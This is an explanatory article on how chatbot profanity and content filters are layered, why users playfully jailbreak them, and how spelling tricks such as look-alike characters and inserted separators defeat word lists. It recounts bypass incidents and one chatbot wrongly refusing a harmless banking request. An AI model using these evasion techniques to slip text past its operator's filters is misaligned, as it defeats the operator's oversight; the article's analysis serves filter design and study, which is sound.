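# Getting Chatbots to Swear for Fun: How Users Get Past Profanity and Content Filters, and What That Shows About the Filters

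## The layers that keep a chatbot from swearing

A deployed chatbot is a language model that a company offers to the public in a product, such as a general assistant like ChatGPT, a shop's customer-service agent or a video game character. Most of these companies would rather their chatbots did not swear, so they add content filters. A content filter is any part of the system meant to stop unwanted text from going in or coming out, and a profanity filter is a content filter for swear words and slurs.

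Some users enjoy getting past these filters. Epic Games put an AI-voiced Darth Vader into its game Fortnite in May 2025. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that the character cursed at a player on the first day, although Epic had written instructions and built filters to prevent it. Why such filters fail depends on which part of the system does the filtering and who set it up.

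Three parties shape what a chatbot says. The model maker trains the language model. The operator builds a product on that model and decides what the product is for. The user types or talks. One company can be both maker and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls the operator the "developer".

The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It learned those probabilities from a very large body of human writing that included swearing, so it can produce swear words. Wilton (2026) reports in *Sweary AI* on tests by Vals, a firm that benchmarks language models, in which a few models swore in the record of their internal working when a task went badly.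 One of them, Inkling 2 Small, wrote the same four-letter word about 316 times across 50 of its 2,655 runs, though 241 of those came from two runs that had malfunctioned. None of the swearing was in text sent to users. If a chatbot never swears in public, either something has made those tokens unlikely or something catches them before they reach the user.

### One message, from keyboard to screen

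A customer might ask a furniture shop's chatbot where their sofa is and want the answer to include a swear word, such as "damn".

Many products first run a check on the customer's input. In the simplest case, the check compares the text with a word list, a fixed list of forbidden strings. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models along with filters for them, and its *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a ready-made version. The operator can tick a box to turn on a list of profanities that AWS maintains, and can add up to 10,000 words or phrases of up to three words each. The filter looks for exact matches, so it doesn't catch a customer who asks for "a swear word" without typing one.

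The other common tool is a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely a text is to break a rule. Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks text. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes a system in which classifiers rate both the user's text and the Gemini model's reply on a four-step scale from negligible to high, and the operator picks the step at which blocking begins. Word lists and classifiers both produce misses, which are forbidden texts they let through, and false alarms, which are acceptable texts they block. A stricter threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms.

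AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens when the input check blocks a message. The system discards the model's work on the request and returns a reply that the operator wrote in advance. To the customer, it looks as if the chatbot declined, though the model had no part in the decision.

When a message passes, the operator's software places a system prompt ahead of it and sends both to the model. The system prompt contains standing instructions about the chatbot's name, job and manners, and the user normally does not see it. The shop's system prompt might ask for polite language in every reply. The model receives the instructions and the customer's message together as tokens, and its maker tries to train it to rank them when they conflict. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, and last a set of guidelines that context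 alone can override. One of those guidelines is against swearing, and a user's request for a realistic pirate is enough to override it. Under this ranking, the shop's request for politeness takes priority over the customer's request for a "damn". A system prompt can steer the model but cannot check whether it complied, so Google advises operators to combine clear instructions with filters instead of relying on either alone.

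The model's own training is the next layer, and it acts as the model writes its reply. After the model first learns from text, the maker trains it further on conversations and rewards the kinds of reply it wants. This makes refusal much more likely than compliance in situations where the maker wants the model to refuse. The model can decline outright, report on the sofa without swearing, or do as the customer asked. The training changes how likely swear words are but doesn't delete them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that no training process covers everything, because real use keeps producing situations that appear only at scale. The operator chose the model and wrote the system prompt, but it can't retrain the model at this point, so it depends on the maker for the rest.

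The reply may then go through output moderation, which checks the chatbot's message before it is sent. This is the first check outside the model that is applied to the reply's actual words. If the model wrote "Your damn sofa is in Leeds", a word list containing "damn" would produce a match here, even though the customer's message had passed the same list.

Products differ in what they do after flagging a reply. AWS's filter replaces the reply with text the operator has prepared. It can also mask only part of a reply, but according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, it does this only for sensitive information such as names and email addresses. A customer asking about a sofa therefore loses the whole answer if it contains one "damn". Google's filter sends the operator's software an error code and none of the blocked text, according to Google's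 *Safety settings*.

A product can also cut off a reply or end the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that when certain people's names came up, ChatGPT stopped its reply with an error message and closed the session. Developers who used OpenAI's models directly had no trouble with the names, so the block was in the product, not the model. One name, David Mayer, was blocked by mistake, which OpenAI blamed on one of its tools. In Fortnite, Epic had Darth Vader leave a player's squad if the player kept trying to make him swear.

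Text that passes the filters appears on the screen or goes to a speech synthesiser. A string that matches nothing on a list of banned words can still sound like a swear word when read aloud.

Most of these steps are optional. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an evaluation of one external filter, treats the model's training as one layer of protection and the filter as another, which an application can run before the model writes and, optionally, after. Each extra check takes computing time and blocks some harmless requests. An operator with patient users and a reliable model may decide that one check is enough.

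### Four kinds of unwanted text

"Content filter" is a loose term that covers swearing, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous instructions, and operators object to each for different reasons.

Swearing is the use of taboo words, even when they insult nobody, as in "The damn parcel is late." Operators object to it mainly because of tone and audience. A bank wants its chatbot to sound professional, a game may have ten-year-old players, and a clip of a company's chatbot swearing spreads easily online.

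Slurs and hate speech attack people for who they are. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines hate as text that insults, denounces or dehumanises a person or group on the basis of an identity such as race, religion or gender. It has a separate category for insults, which covers language that demeans or mocks. Hate speech doesn't have to include swear words. The claim that everybody from a certain country is a thief contains nothing that a profanity list would match, yet it does far more damage than a "damn". The operator has to consider the people being attacked and, in some countries, the law.

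Whether sexual content is acceptable depends largely on who is reading. The operator of an adult fiction service may want it, but the operator of a homework helper does not. Dangerous instructions, such as directions for making a weapon, do their harm outside the conversation and may contain no profanity.

Operators have more control over some of the four than others. Google builds protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, into every Gemini model, and operators cannot turn these off. Operators can adjust the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and a broader class of dangerous content. Swearing has no category of its own. In November 2025 Google still described its hate speech category as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane", but its newer description refers to promoting violence or inciting hatred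 against groups. An operator who read the old description and set the filter to its strictest level could reasonably have expected it to block "damn", but the new description gives no reason to expect that.

AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* assigns hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct to a content classifier, but leaves profanity to word filters, whose other suggested use is blocking competitors' names. This seems to match how most operators regard profanity, since a swear word in a customer-service chat is unwelcome in roughly the same way as a competitor's name.

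### What counts as a playful attempt

In a playful attempt, a person tries to make a chatbot produce text that its operator meant to block because they enjoy seeing the filter fail. They already know the swear word and could type it themselves if they only wanted to read it.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, give some evidence that people like this exist. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, they interviewed 28 people who had set out to make language models misbehave. They described the activity as limit-seeking and non-malicious, with curiosity and fun among its main motives. They recruited first among the most active participants in online discussions of such attacks and relied on participants' own accounts of their intentions, so the interviews can't show what share of all attempts come from people like this.

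Someone who wants harmful help, such as weapon instructions, is after the content and would prefer no filter at all, whereas a playful attempt to get past the filter would be pointless without one. The two can look alike to the operator because both involve a user pushing against a refusal, but the damage from a success is very different.

Swearing at a chatbot is different from getting one to swear. A third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one, according to a report covered in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026). A user who curses at a slow assistant may set off an input check without caring what the assistant says back.

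A chatbot can also swear without anyone having bypassed a filter. In the summer of 2026, users reported that ChatGPT had begun to swear unprompted in ordinary conversations. *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026), on the Russian technology site Hi-News.ru, noted that this coincided with a new model for free users, GPT-5.6 Luna, and that OpenAI had confirmed nothing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described the same behavior in English. A bypass is an exchange in which text the operator meant to block reaches the user. If OpenAI had no objection to ChatGPT swearing in those chats, there was no bypass.

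### Present and not working

A chatbot can have a filter and still swear because of how the filter is set or what it is designed to detect. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, on the ground that the model's own behaviour covers most uses. AWS lets an operator set the profanity filter to report what it detects without blocking it, which is useful for trials but easy to forget. The same filter has separate switches for input and output, so an operator can filter what customers type but not the chatbot's replies. A hate speech classifier that is on and set to strict may still correctly pass "Your damn sofa is in Leeds", because the sentence is not hateful.

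Other failures occur even when the settings are correct. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, if a language model can produce any finite string of text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so better engineering cannot produce a filter that does both. The proof does not show how often real filters err, or that they are useless.

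It also allows for policies that a program can enforce perfectly, such as "No reply may contain the letters d, a, m, n in a row." A few lines of code can apply that rule without error, but they will block a reply about eternal damnation and pass one that contains "d4mn". The shop wanted a different policy, that the chatbot does not swear, and nobody has yet written that down precisely enough for a program to apply.

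## Who tries to break the filter, and why

Many ordinary users try to get around a chatbot's refusals. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed UK adults in June and July 2024. About a quarter of those who used chatbots every week had tried to get a chatbot to give an answer it had at first refused to give. The question covered refusals of every kind, so the figure is not specific to swearing.

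### One regular user in four

Grosse and Ebert recruited participants through Prolific, a service that pays people to fill in questionnaires. They first screened 3,270 adults who closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, then invited the 1,166 who used a chatbot at least weekly to a longer survey. Of the 1,043 who completed it, they dropped 137 who had failed a control question, answered too fast or turned out not to use chatbots. That left 906 people, 93% of whom used ChatGPT.

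Security researchers call attempts to overcome the limits that a maker has built into a system jailbreaking. People can do this without thinking of it as jailbreaking, so Grosse and Ebert kept the word out of the questionnaire. They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. They asked those who said yes whether they had ever tried to make it produce what it had refused, and then asked those who had tried why they did so.

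In answer to the first question, 483 people said they had never encountered a refusal, 186 had encountered one and 165 several. Among those who had encountered at least one, 107 had never tried to get past it, 114 had tried once and 117 had tried several times. The questionnaire option read "frequently", which is stronger than the "several times" in the paper's results. About two-thirds of the people who had encountered a refusal had tried to get around one. Some of them may have encountered refusals because they were trying to get them.

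The paper gives this result as "a fourth" in its abstract and 28% in its results section. Both refer to the same 231 people, but "a fourth" seems to be out of all 906 participants, while 28% is apparently out of the 834 who answered the question about refusals.

| Had tried to get a refused answer | People | Share of 906 | Share of 834 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once | 114 | 12.6% | 13.7% |
| Several times | 117 | 12.9% | 14.0% |
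| At least once | 231 | 25.5% | 27.7% |

The discussion section rounds the figure up to "nearly a third", which neither total supports. Weekly users made up 35.7% of the adults screened, so roughly 9% of UK adults had tried by mid-2024, not counting anyone who used chatbots less than once a week.

Participants could give several reasons for trying, and three each applied to a little over half of the 231: exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries (129), entertainment (121), and getting a particular piece of information (120). Grosse and Ebert added the option about boundaries after people who tested an early version of the questionnaire suggested it.

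Two participants wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book with a chatbot's help and needed a gory scene. The other was sure that the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Both described false alarms, and both were trying to correct the filter rather than beat it for its own sake. The 120 people who wanted information may include many more like them.

Men were more likely to have tried; women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of those who had tried. People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried. So were the newest and longest-standing users, compared with those in between. Age made no clear difference. But when Grosse and Ebert put traits like these into a single regression model, none predicted who had tried. An operator could not use these results to predict which users will try.

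The survey relies on what people remembered and were willing to admit, and it counts attempts whether or not they worked. It may also have missed some attempts to get profanity, because the questionnaire illustrated a refusal with someone who "wanted to know something". A participant who had once pressed ChatGPT for a rude limerick might not have thought to mention it. Swearing could account for many or very few of the 121 answers about entertainment.

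Many more people can now try to break the filter. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, up substantially from the summer of 2024, and that roughly a quarter use them daily. Newer figures on motive are scarce. The largest recent collections record what people type, and motive is hard to infer from that. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, volunteers shared a year of ChatGPT conversations up to June 2026, and researchers sorted 3.4 million of them by subject. The subject doesn't show whether someone wanted a forbidden word out of boredom or for a character in their novel.

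### The people who posted their attempts

The interviews by Inie and colleagues give motives in people's own words, but they are now dated, as they come from a time when breaking ChatGPT was a new hobby with a few well-known practitioners. The researchers started with the most active of these and asked each interviewee to suggest others. One participant thought the whole scene was perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter. The 28 interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Nearly all were men, in part because only four of the twelve people approached who were not men agreed to an interview.

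Most of them attacked models for fun in their own time. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described wondering whether the model would do some small thing, then spending an hour or two on trial and error. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. Many also did it because they worried about how people might misuse the models, and one wanted the public to understand that the safeguards fail quickly against a clever opponent. A few hoped the hobby would get them hired.

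The researchers identified five traits of the activity from the interviews. People seek limits, mean no harm, and work by hand instead of running automated attacks. They also work as a loose team, borrowing each other's ideas and taking care to credit them. Finally, they have what the researchers call an alchemist mindset, a willingness to mix things together without knowing why the result works. The researchers named the activity "LLM red teaming", after the military exercise in which part of an army plays the enemy to find its own side's weak points.

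The claim that these users mean no harm needs the most caution. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. They also define red teaming partly by open sharing and describe it as inherently non-malicious. Their sample and definition therefore exclude someone who secretly attacks a chatbot to cause harm, as well as a teenager who gets a game character to swear and tells only one friend. A sample of people who publish their attempts cannot show how common malice is, and it probably overstates how much an audience matters to most people who try.

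The UK survey somewhat supports that suspicion. Its respondents wanted a specific answer as often as they wanted fun, while the enthusiasts of 2022 talked far more about curiosity and play. Grosse and Ebert themselves noted the contrast with earlier work.

Inie and colleagues also collected the metaphors that participants used. The most common treated the model as a fortress, with walls, guards and back doors. Other participants spoke of pushing it into a corner, steering it like a vehicle or dealing with ethics that somebody had "baked" into it. The fortress metaphor fits a word list, which sits outside the model and either blocks text or lets it through. The baking metaphor is closer for the model's own training, which has no such clear boundary. The fortress metaphor also explains some of the appeal of breaking filters, because getting past a wall is an obvious goal and players can easily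 tell when they have succeeded.

### What makes it a game

On 4 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT appeared, the programmer Simon Willison published the rules of a game in *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022). The player asks ChatGPT for ideas for crimes, which it refuses to give, and then has to persuade it to answer. Willison found working out how to do this "gloriously entertaining". He also observed that the game worked only because OpenAI had put so much effort into preventing ChatGPT from answering.

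ChatGPT was then a free research preview, so a failed attempt took only the time needed to type it. The reply came back straight away, and the player could see whether the attempt had worked. No technical skill was necessary. Inie and colleagues contrast this with older kinds of tinkering, such as getting around a phone maker's controls, which took specialised knowledge. Swearing suits the format especially well because players can all see whether a reply contains "damn", whereas they may disagree about whether a vague list of misdeeds counts as "ideas for crimes".

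Other players also used the language of games. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) profiled Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who compared a successful prompt to unlocking the next level. He built a website where visitors could submit prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. He also wrote a newsletter that he said had several thousand followers.

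For some people, much of the pleasure came from having an audience. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees, who had once performed improvised comedy, saw posting an exchange and answering the replies as part of the same play. Another got ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and around 100,000 people saw the result. That request didn't require getting past a filter, but much of what drew people to jailbreaking also drew them to odd requests like this one.

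Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that most of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior". She placed it in a tradition going back to the people who learned to manipulate the telephone system in the 1950s. She thought it could give people a sense of control over a new technology, but added that people could also use the same methods for less playful purposes.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them, but would warn, suspend or even ban users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies. A ban takes away a user's free retries, and Darth Vader leaving a player's squad in Fortnite was a milder penalty of the same kind.

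### Whether "jailbreaking" is the right word

Grosse and Ebert found that a quarter of regular users were jailbreakers by their definition, but suggested that "exploring a new technology" might describe most cases better. When Inie and colleagues asked early enthusiasts what they called the activity, six said prompt engineering, three said gaming and only two said jailbreaking. Participants also gave at least 18 other names, including spellcasting.

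The argument for a milder word than "attack" is based on what people are trying to do. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he had used a jailbreak prompt to get ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. That hardly seems like an attack, even though the model had resisted. The choice of word also influences operators, who will naturally want to block every attempt if they see each one as an attack. Grosse and Ebert suggest that some attempts may not need a strict defence, and that a chatbot could offer an experimental mode with looser limits for people who want to play.

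The argument for keeping the word is that it describes an act, which is the same whatever the person's mood. Grosse and Ebert use it throughout for this reason, defining it by the outcome the user wants. They also point out that exploring can do damage. For example, an employee who idly tests a company chatbot with access to payroll data may see a colleague's salary. They concede that an operator may struggle to tell playful behaviour from a real attack.

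The milder word seems fairer when judging users, since it doesn't imply that a bored customer is an intruder. The choice of word matters much less when testing a filter, because a word list that misses "d4mn" misses it no matter who types it.

A harder objection is that people can also enjoy doing harm. In *It Was Smart for an AI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Gaumond and Wittes (2023) warned that many bigots find mass-producing hate speech "fun and profitable". They didn't estimate how many, but the objection holds even if the number is small. A bigot who enjoyed getting a chatbot to write racist verse could truthfully have ticked "fun or entertainment" in the UK survey, so the 121 answers under that heading are evidence of amusement but not of good intentions.

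The article also shows how hard it is to infer a user's motive from a transcript. Gaumond and Wittes set out to get bigoted text from ChatGPT to expose a weakness, and described their work as a kind of white-hat hacking, which means breaking into a system to help its owner fix it. Gaumond got a sexist song on the seventh prompt. Someone who wanted the song for its own sake could have had much the same conversation.

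One of Inie and colleagues' participants suggested a more practical test, based on who sees the result. He argued that it is no great problem if a person gets a private chatbot to write something rude that nobody else reads, but it is a problem if a user can trick a chatbot that posts on social media into abusing other people. This test works well for swearing but less well for hate speech, because a chatbot can produce a great deal of it and a user can copy it out of a private chat and post it anywhere.

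The bigots Gaumond and Wittes warn about want the text itself, so their attempts are not playful, even if they enjoy them. Some cases fall in between, such as a user who gets a chatbot to produce a slur purely for shock. The user may enjoy this in the same way as getting it to say "damn", but the people the slur targets have more reason to object.

### Swearing at a chatbot

A newer finding, which Cawley covered in November 2026, is that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. It comes from a company called Searchable. The Taiwanese news report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) says that Searchable analysed anonymised messages US users had sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. A Ukrainian report, *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (24 Канал, 2026), puts the number of messages at 8 million and notes that users had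 shared them voluntarily. People who agree to share their chats may not be typical of other users.

Searchable counted 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000 that Americans typed or spoke to a chatbot, according to a passage quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026). The article calls the study a survey, but it was a word count, which has the advantage over the UK survey of not relying on memory.

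It still measures swearing at chatbots, though, not attempts to make them swear, and the reasons for the two differ. 葉 reports that 52% of the hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. These users wanted the chatbot to work properly. Only 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. The two activities could overlap in those cases, although a person who curses at a refusal may then give up. A count of derogatory words would also miss a user who politely asked for "a swear word" and got one.

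A user who is annoyed with a chatbot may start playing with it. Ashley Beauchamp, for example, got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear after it failed to help him find a parcel. Counting insults cannot show how often users go from annoyance to play.

The figure of a third depends on the method, even as a measure of rudeness. heise online's *Men insult AI bots* reports a survey by the German industry association Bitkom in which 9% of men and 3% of women insulted chatbots. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports one by the chatbot vendor Tidio in which most people said they had sworn at a chatbot at least once. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and far more people will have sworn at a chatbot once than do so habitually. The gender difference is more consistent. Searchable found that men used 33% more derogatory language than women,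 Bitkom also found men more likely to insult chatbots, and men were over-represented among those in the UK survey who had tried to get past a refusal.

A company can object to users abusing its chatbot without objecting to users coaxing it to swear. A new usage policy from Anthropic, which makes Claude, took effect on 12 November 2026 and forbids sustained and needless abuse or cruelty towards the company's models. Spending an evening politely coaxing a "damn" out of Claude does not obviously break that rule, but insulting it every day for a month may well do so, even if Claude never swears back.

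## Word lists and how spelling defeats them

A word list is the easiest part of a filter for a user to test, because it treats the same string the same way every time. A user who finds that the list blocks "damn" but allows "d4mn" can rely on that result until somebody edits the filter.

### From text to match

A word-list filter works in four steps. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot has written "Your D4MN sofa is in Leeds" and "damn" is on the list.

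1. The filter normalises the text, which means rewriting it in a standard form. It might change capitals to small letters and "4" to "a", giving "your damn sofa is in leeds". It does this to a copy, so if the reply passes, the customer still sees the original.
2. It splits the copy into words at the spaces and punctuation marks.
3. It compares each word with the list and finds "damn".
4. It acts on the match, for example by blocking the reply, masking the word or replacing it with a milder one.

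Replacing banned words can also corrupt harmless ones. A filter that changes "ass" to "butt" wherever the letters occur turns "classic" into "clbuttic". Most failures, though, come from how the filter normalises and compares words.

### Whole words or strings inside words

With whole-word matching, an entry for "damn" catches only that word, so the shop's filter would pass "damned", "damnit" and "goddamn" until somebody added each of them. With substring matching, the filter looks for those four letters in sequence anywhere in the text, so one entry catches all of these forms and any others nobody thought of. But it also catches "damnation", and an entry for "hell" would stop the chatbot from saying "hello" or addressing a customer called Michelle. *Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls substring matching much more dangerous than whole-word matching.

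Some programmers choose to block listed words even inside longer ones. *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* (Veale, 2024) describes one such filter, WordFilter, which Darius Kazemi wrote for bots that post automatically on Twitter. It has about 70 entries, and it blocks any text containing "snigger" or the scientific term "homology" because each of those words contains an entry. That may be acceptable for a bot, which can generate another post, but a customer who loses a harmless answer has to ask again.

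Kazemi wanted to prevent accidental hate speech but did not object to ordinary swearing, so WordFilter blocks "crazy" and "idiot" but leaves out most common swear words. It would be the wrong list for an operator who wants to keep a shop's chatbot polite.

The best-known false alarm from substring matching dates from April 1996. The internet provider AOL, which had just entered the UK market, rejected sign-ups from people who lived in Scunthorpe because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell a strong swear word. According to Smith (2016), in *What Made Scunthorpe Famous*, customer support told one resident that AOL now spelled his town's name with an "o" instead of a "u". A spokeswoman told the local paper that AOL had "renamed the town in order not to cause offense" while its technicians worked to remove the block. Programmers now call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

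Bigger companies have made the same mistake since. In 2004 Google's SafeSearch, which hides sexual material from search results, was hiding the Sussex Archaeological Society because of the last three letters of "Sussex". Matt Cutts of Google defended this by saying that people who turned SafeSearch on mostly accepted a cautious filter. In 2016 a band called October Drift could post on Facebook about a concert in Scunthorpe but could not pay to promote the post. The band could appeal, but The Independent reported in *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word ‘Scunthorpe’ in them* that appeals took so long that last-minute posts cleared the filter only after the concert.

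The problem still affects what people write. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium renamed Shub-Niggurath, a god from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, to Shub-Gorath in a new game. Chaosium cited both automatic filters and the comfort of people around the gaming table, according to Girdwood (2026) in *Why Chaosium changed Shub-Niggurath to Shub-Gorath for Old Ones Origins*.

The usual remedy is a second list, of exceptions, which the filter checks before it acts. This works for Scunthorpe, but the operator usually learns that a word needs an exception only after the filter has wrongly flagged it. Other remedies are worse. When Hotmail's filter rejected Craig Cockburn's surname in 2004, the company at first advised him to spell it with a zero, the same trick people use to get real swear words past a list.

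In May 2020, Twitter's filter blocked a harmless name but let misspellings of it through. Dominic Cummings, an adviser to the British prime minister, had dominated the news for almost a week, but the filter kept his surname out of the list of trending topics because it contains a sexual term. According to a Guardian report quoted in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*, misspellings such as "#cummnings" appeared there instead.

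### When the whole word matches

Whole-word matching would not have flagged Scunthorpe or Sussex, but it still catches innocent uses of a listed word. In 2008 a news site belonging to the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group, automatically changed "gay" to "homosexual" in its stories. Smith cites a report on the sprinter Tyson Gay, in which "Homosexual" slowed down too early and the rest of the field nearly caught him.

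A British bank's chatbot seems to have made a similar mistake in January 2025. David Birch, a financial technology commentator, asked Virgin Money's chatbot whether he could merge two Virgin Money ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. Hogg (2025) reports in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* that the chatbot answered "Please don't use words like that" and warned that it would not continue the chat if he did. Birch posted a screenshot and asked the bank which words it had banned. Virgin Money apologised, took the chatbot down and confirmed that he could merge the accounts.

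The obvious explanation is that somebody had put "virgin" on a word list. The bank wrote that there was "more at work than just single word exception" but did not explain what else was involved. The older chatbot used basic language processing, and the bank's newer assistant, Redi, did not make the same mistake when given Birch's request. One test message containing the bank's own name would have revealed the problem before a customer found it.

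### Counting the spellings

A word list misses some swearing because it matches only the strings on it, and people can write a word in many ways that readers still recognise.

Take "blast", a mild and rather old-fashioned British oath. Suppose that three of its letters have two look-alikes each: "1" and "|" for "l", "4" and "@" for "a", and "5" and "$" for "s". Each of those letters can then appear in three ways, while "b" and "t" stay as they are. The number of spellings is

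1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27.

A user can also put a full stop between letters. Five letters have four gaps, and each gap either has a full stop or doesn't, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns. Any pattern can go with any spelling, so the total is

27 × 16 = 432.

Only one of the 432 is the ordinary spelling. If the user can fill each gap with a full stop, a hyphen or a space, or leave it empty, the total rises to 27 × 4⁴ = 6,912. If letters can also be repeated, as in "blaaast", there is no upper limit.

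If an operator listed every spelling, at 432 per word, the 10,000 custom entries that AWS allows would run out after 23 words. The operator could instead write six rules that turn each look-alike into its letter and a seventh that deletes full stops. These rules reduce all 432 spellings to "blast", so the list needs only one entry. The same rules work on every other listed word that contains an "l", an "a" or an "s".

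Normalising is also easier to keep up to date. If users find a third look-alike for "a", the number of spellings of "blast" rises from 432 to 576. An operator who normalises adds one rule, while one who lists variants has to add 144 entries for "blast" and more for every other listed word that contains an "a".

### What each kind of normalising catches

Look-alikes and separators are only two of the ways people vary a word. For each main kind of variation, the table gives a mild example, the method that catches it, and an innocent text that the method could block.

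| Variation | Example | What catches it | Possible false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respelling | "daaamn" | Reducing repeated letters to one | "as", if "ass" is on the list |
| Spacing | "d a m n" | Deleting spaces and punctuation | "Amsterdam next week" |
| Look-alike characters | "d4mn" | Changing each character to the letter it resembles | "order 455", if "ass" is on the list |
| Sound-alikes | "dam" | Comparing pronunciation instead of spelling | "the Hoover Dam" |
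| Other languages | "fan", a Swedish oath | A separate list for each language | "ceiling fan" |
| New slang | A word coined last week | Nothing, until somebody lists it | Any older meaning of the word |

Normalising causes the false alarms because the differences in spelling it removes to catch disguised words are sometimes all that separates a swear word from an innocent one. If the filter reduces repeated letters to one, it has to do the same to its own list, or "hell" in the text would become "hel" and no longer match. But "ass" on the list then becomes "as", which matches every sentence containing that word.

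Deleting spaces to catch "d a m n" creates false matches in innocent text. "Amsterdam next week" becomes "amsterdamnextweek", which contains "damn". Whole-word matching can no longer prevent this because the boundaries between words are gone, so the Scunthorpe problem returns for the entire list. Deleting only the punctuation causes fewer false matches, but it still turns "he'll" into "hell".

Replacing digits with letters works well on ordinary prose but badly on customer-service messages, which are full of numbers. If the filter reads "4" as "a" and "5" as "s", order 455 becomes "ass". Some characters are also ambiguous. A "1" can stand for "l" or "i", so the filter has to try both readings or treat the two letters as one.

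The Cyrillic "а" looks identical to the Latin "a" on most screens, but computers store it as a different character. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has its own form of normalisation, which turns variants such as the wide letters of East Asian typesetting into plain ones. It does not merge Cyrillic with Latin, because they are different letters. To treat them as the same, a filter needs a separate table of look-alikes. Applying that table to a message in Russian will produce nonsense strings, a few of which may match the word list by chance.

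Dropped letters need a different method. A filter can catch "dmn" by flagging any word that is one letter away from a listed word such as "damn", but it would then also flag "dawn" and "damp", which a furniture shop has good reason to write.

Sound matters most when a chatbot speaks its replies, but filters that match words by sound have also blocked harmless words in text. In 2008 the free wireless service in Whakatāne, a town in New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's own name. In Māori "wh" usually sounds like an English "f", so the start of the name sounded enough like a swear word to trigger the filter. The town got its name added to the list of exceptions.

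Rewriting characters does not help a filter catch new slang or words from other languages, because they are not disguised forms of words on the list. Smith's example is a crude drawing made of keyboard characters in 1997 chat rooms, which the eggplant emoji had replaced by 2016. A list can also lack a variant of a familiar word, as Epic found when its filters for Darth Vader missed one form of an expletive. The usual solution for unlisted words is a trained classifier.

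An operator can reduce wrongful blocks by blocking only on matches that appear after light normalising, such as converting capitals to lowercase and a few common digits to letters. A match that appears only after the filter deletes spaces or compares sounds is weaker evidence, and the operator can send it for a further check.

### Coca-Cola's two campaigns

Coca-Cola's marketing shows the limits of a word list and the effects of making one very long. During the Super Bowl in February 2015, the company launched a Twitter campaign called #MakeItHappy. When somebody replied to an unpleasant tweet with that hashtag, Coca-Cola's account automatically arranged the tweet's text into a cheerful picture, such as a balloon dog, and posted it.

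Max Read, who then worked at the gossip site Gawker, has described how his colleague Caity Weaver found that Coca-Cola's Twitter account would repeat a white nationalist slogan. Another colleague, Adam Pash, built a bot that fed the account the opening of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* line by line. Read says they did it mainly because "it was funny", though they also thought the campaign insulted people's intelligence. According to The Drum's *Coca-Cola scraps #MakeItHappy Twitter promo following Gawker hijack* (2015), this went on for several hours before Coca-Cola's staff noticed and ended the promotion.

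A list of swear words and slurs would not have stopped Weaver's test. The slogan concerns the future of white children, and every word in it is ordinary. To block it, Coca-Cola would have had to list the whole sentence or ban words as common as "white" and "children".

Later in 2015 the company sold bottles with a name of the customer's choice on the label, and this time it had a list of blocked names. Read found that he could not order a bottle for Hitler or Osama, but he could order one for Himmler, Goering or Usama. The list simply omitted Himmler and Goering. "Usama" is an undisguised, standard spelling of the same Arabic name as "Osama", and a table of look-alike characters would have caught it only if the table treated "u" and "o" as the same letter.

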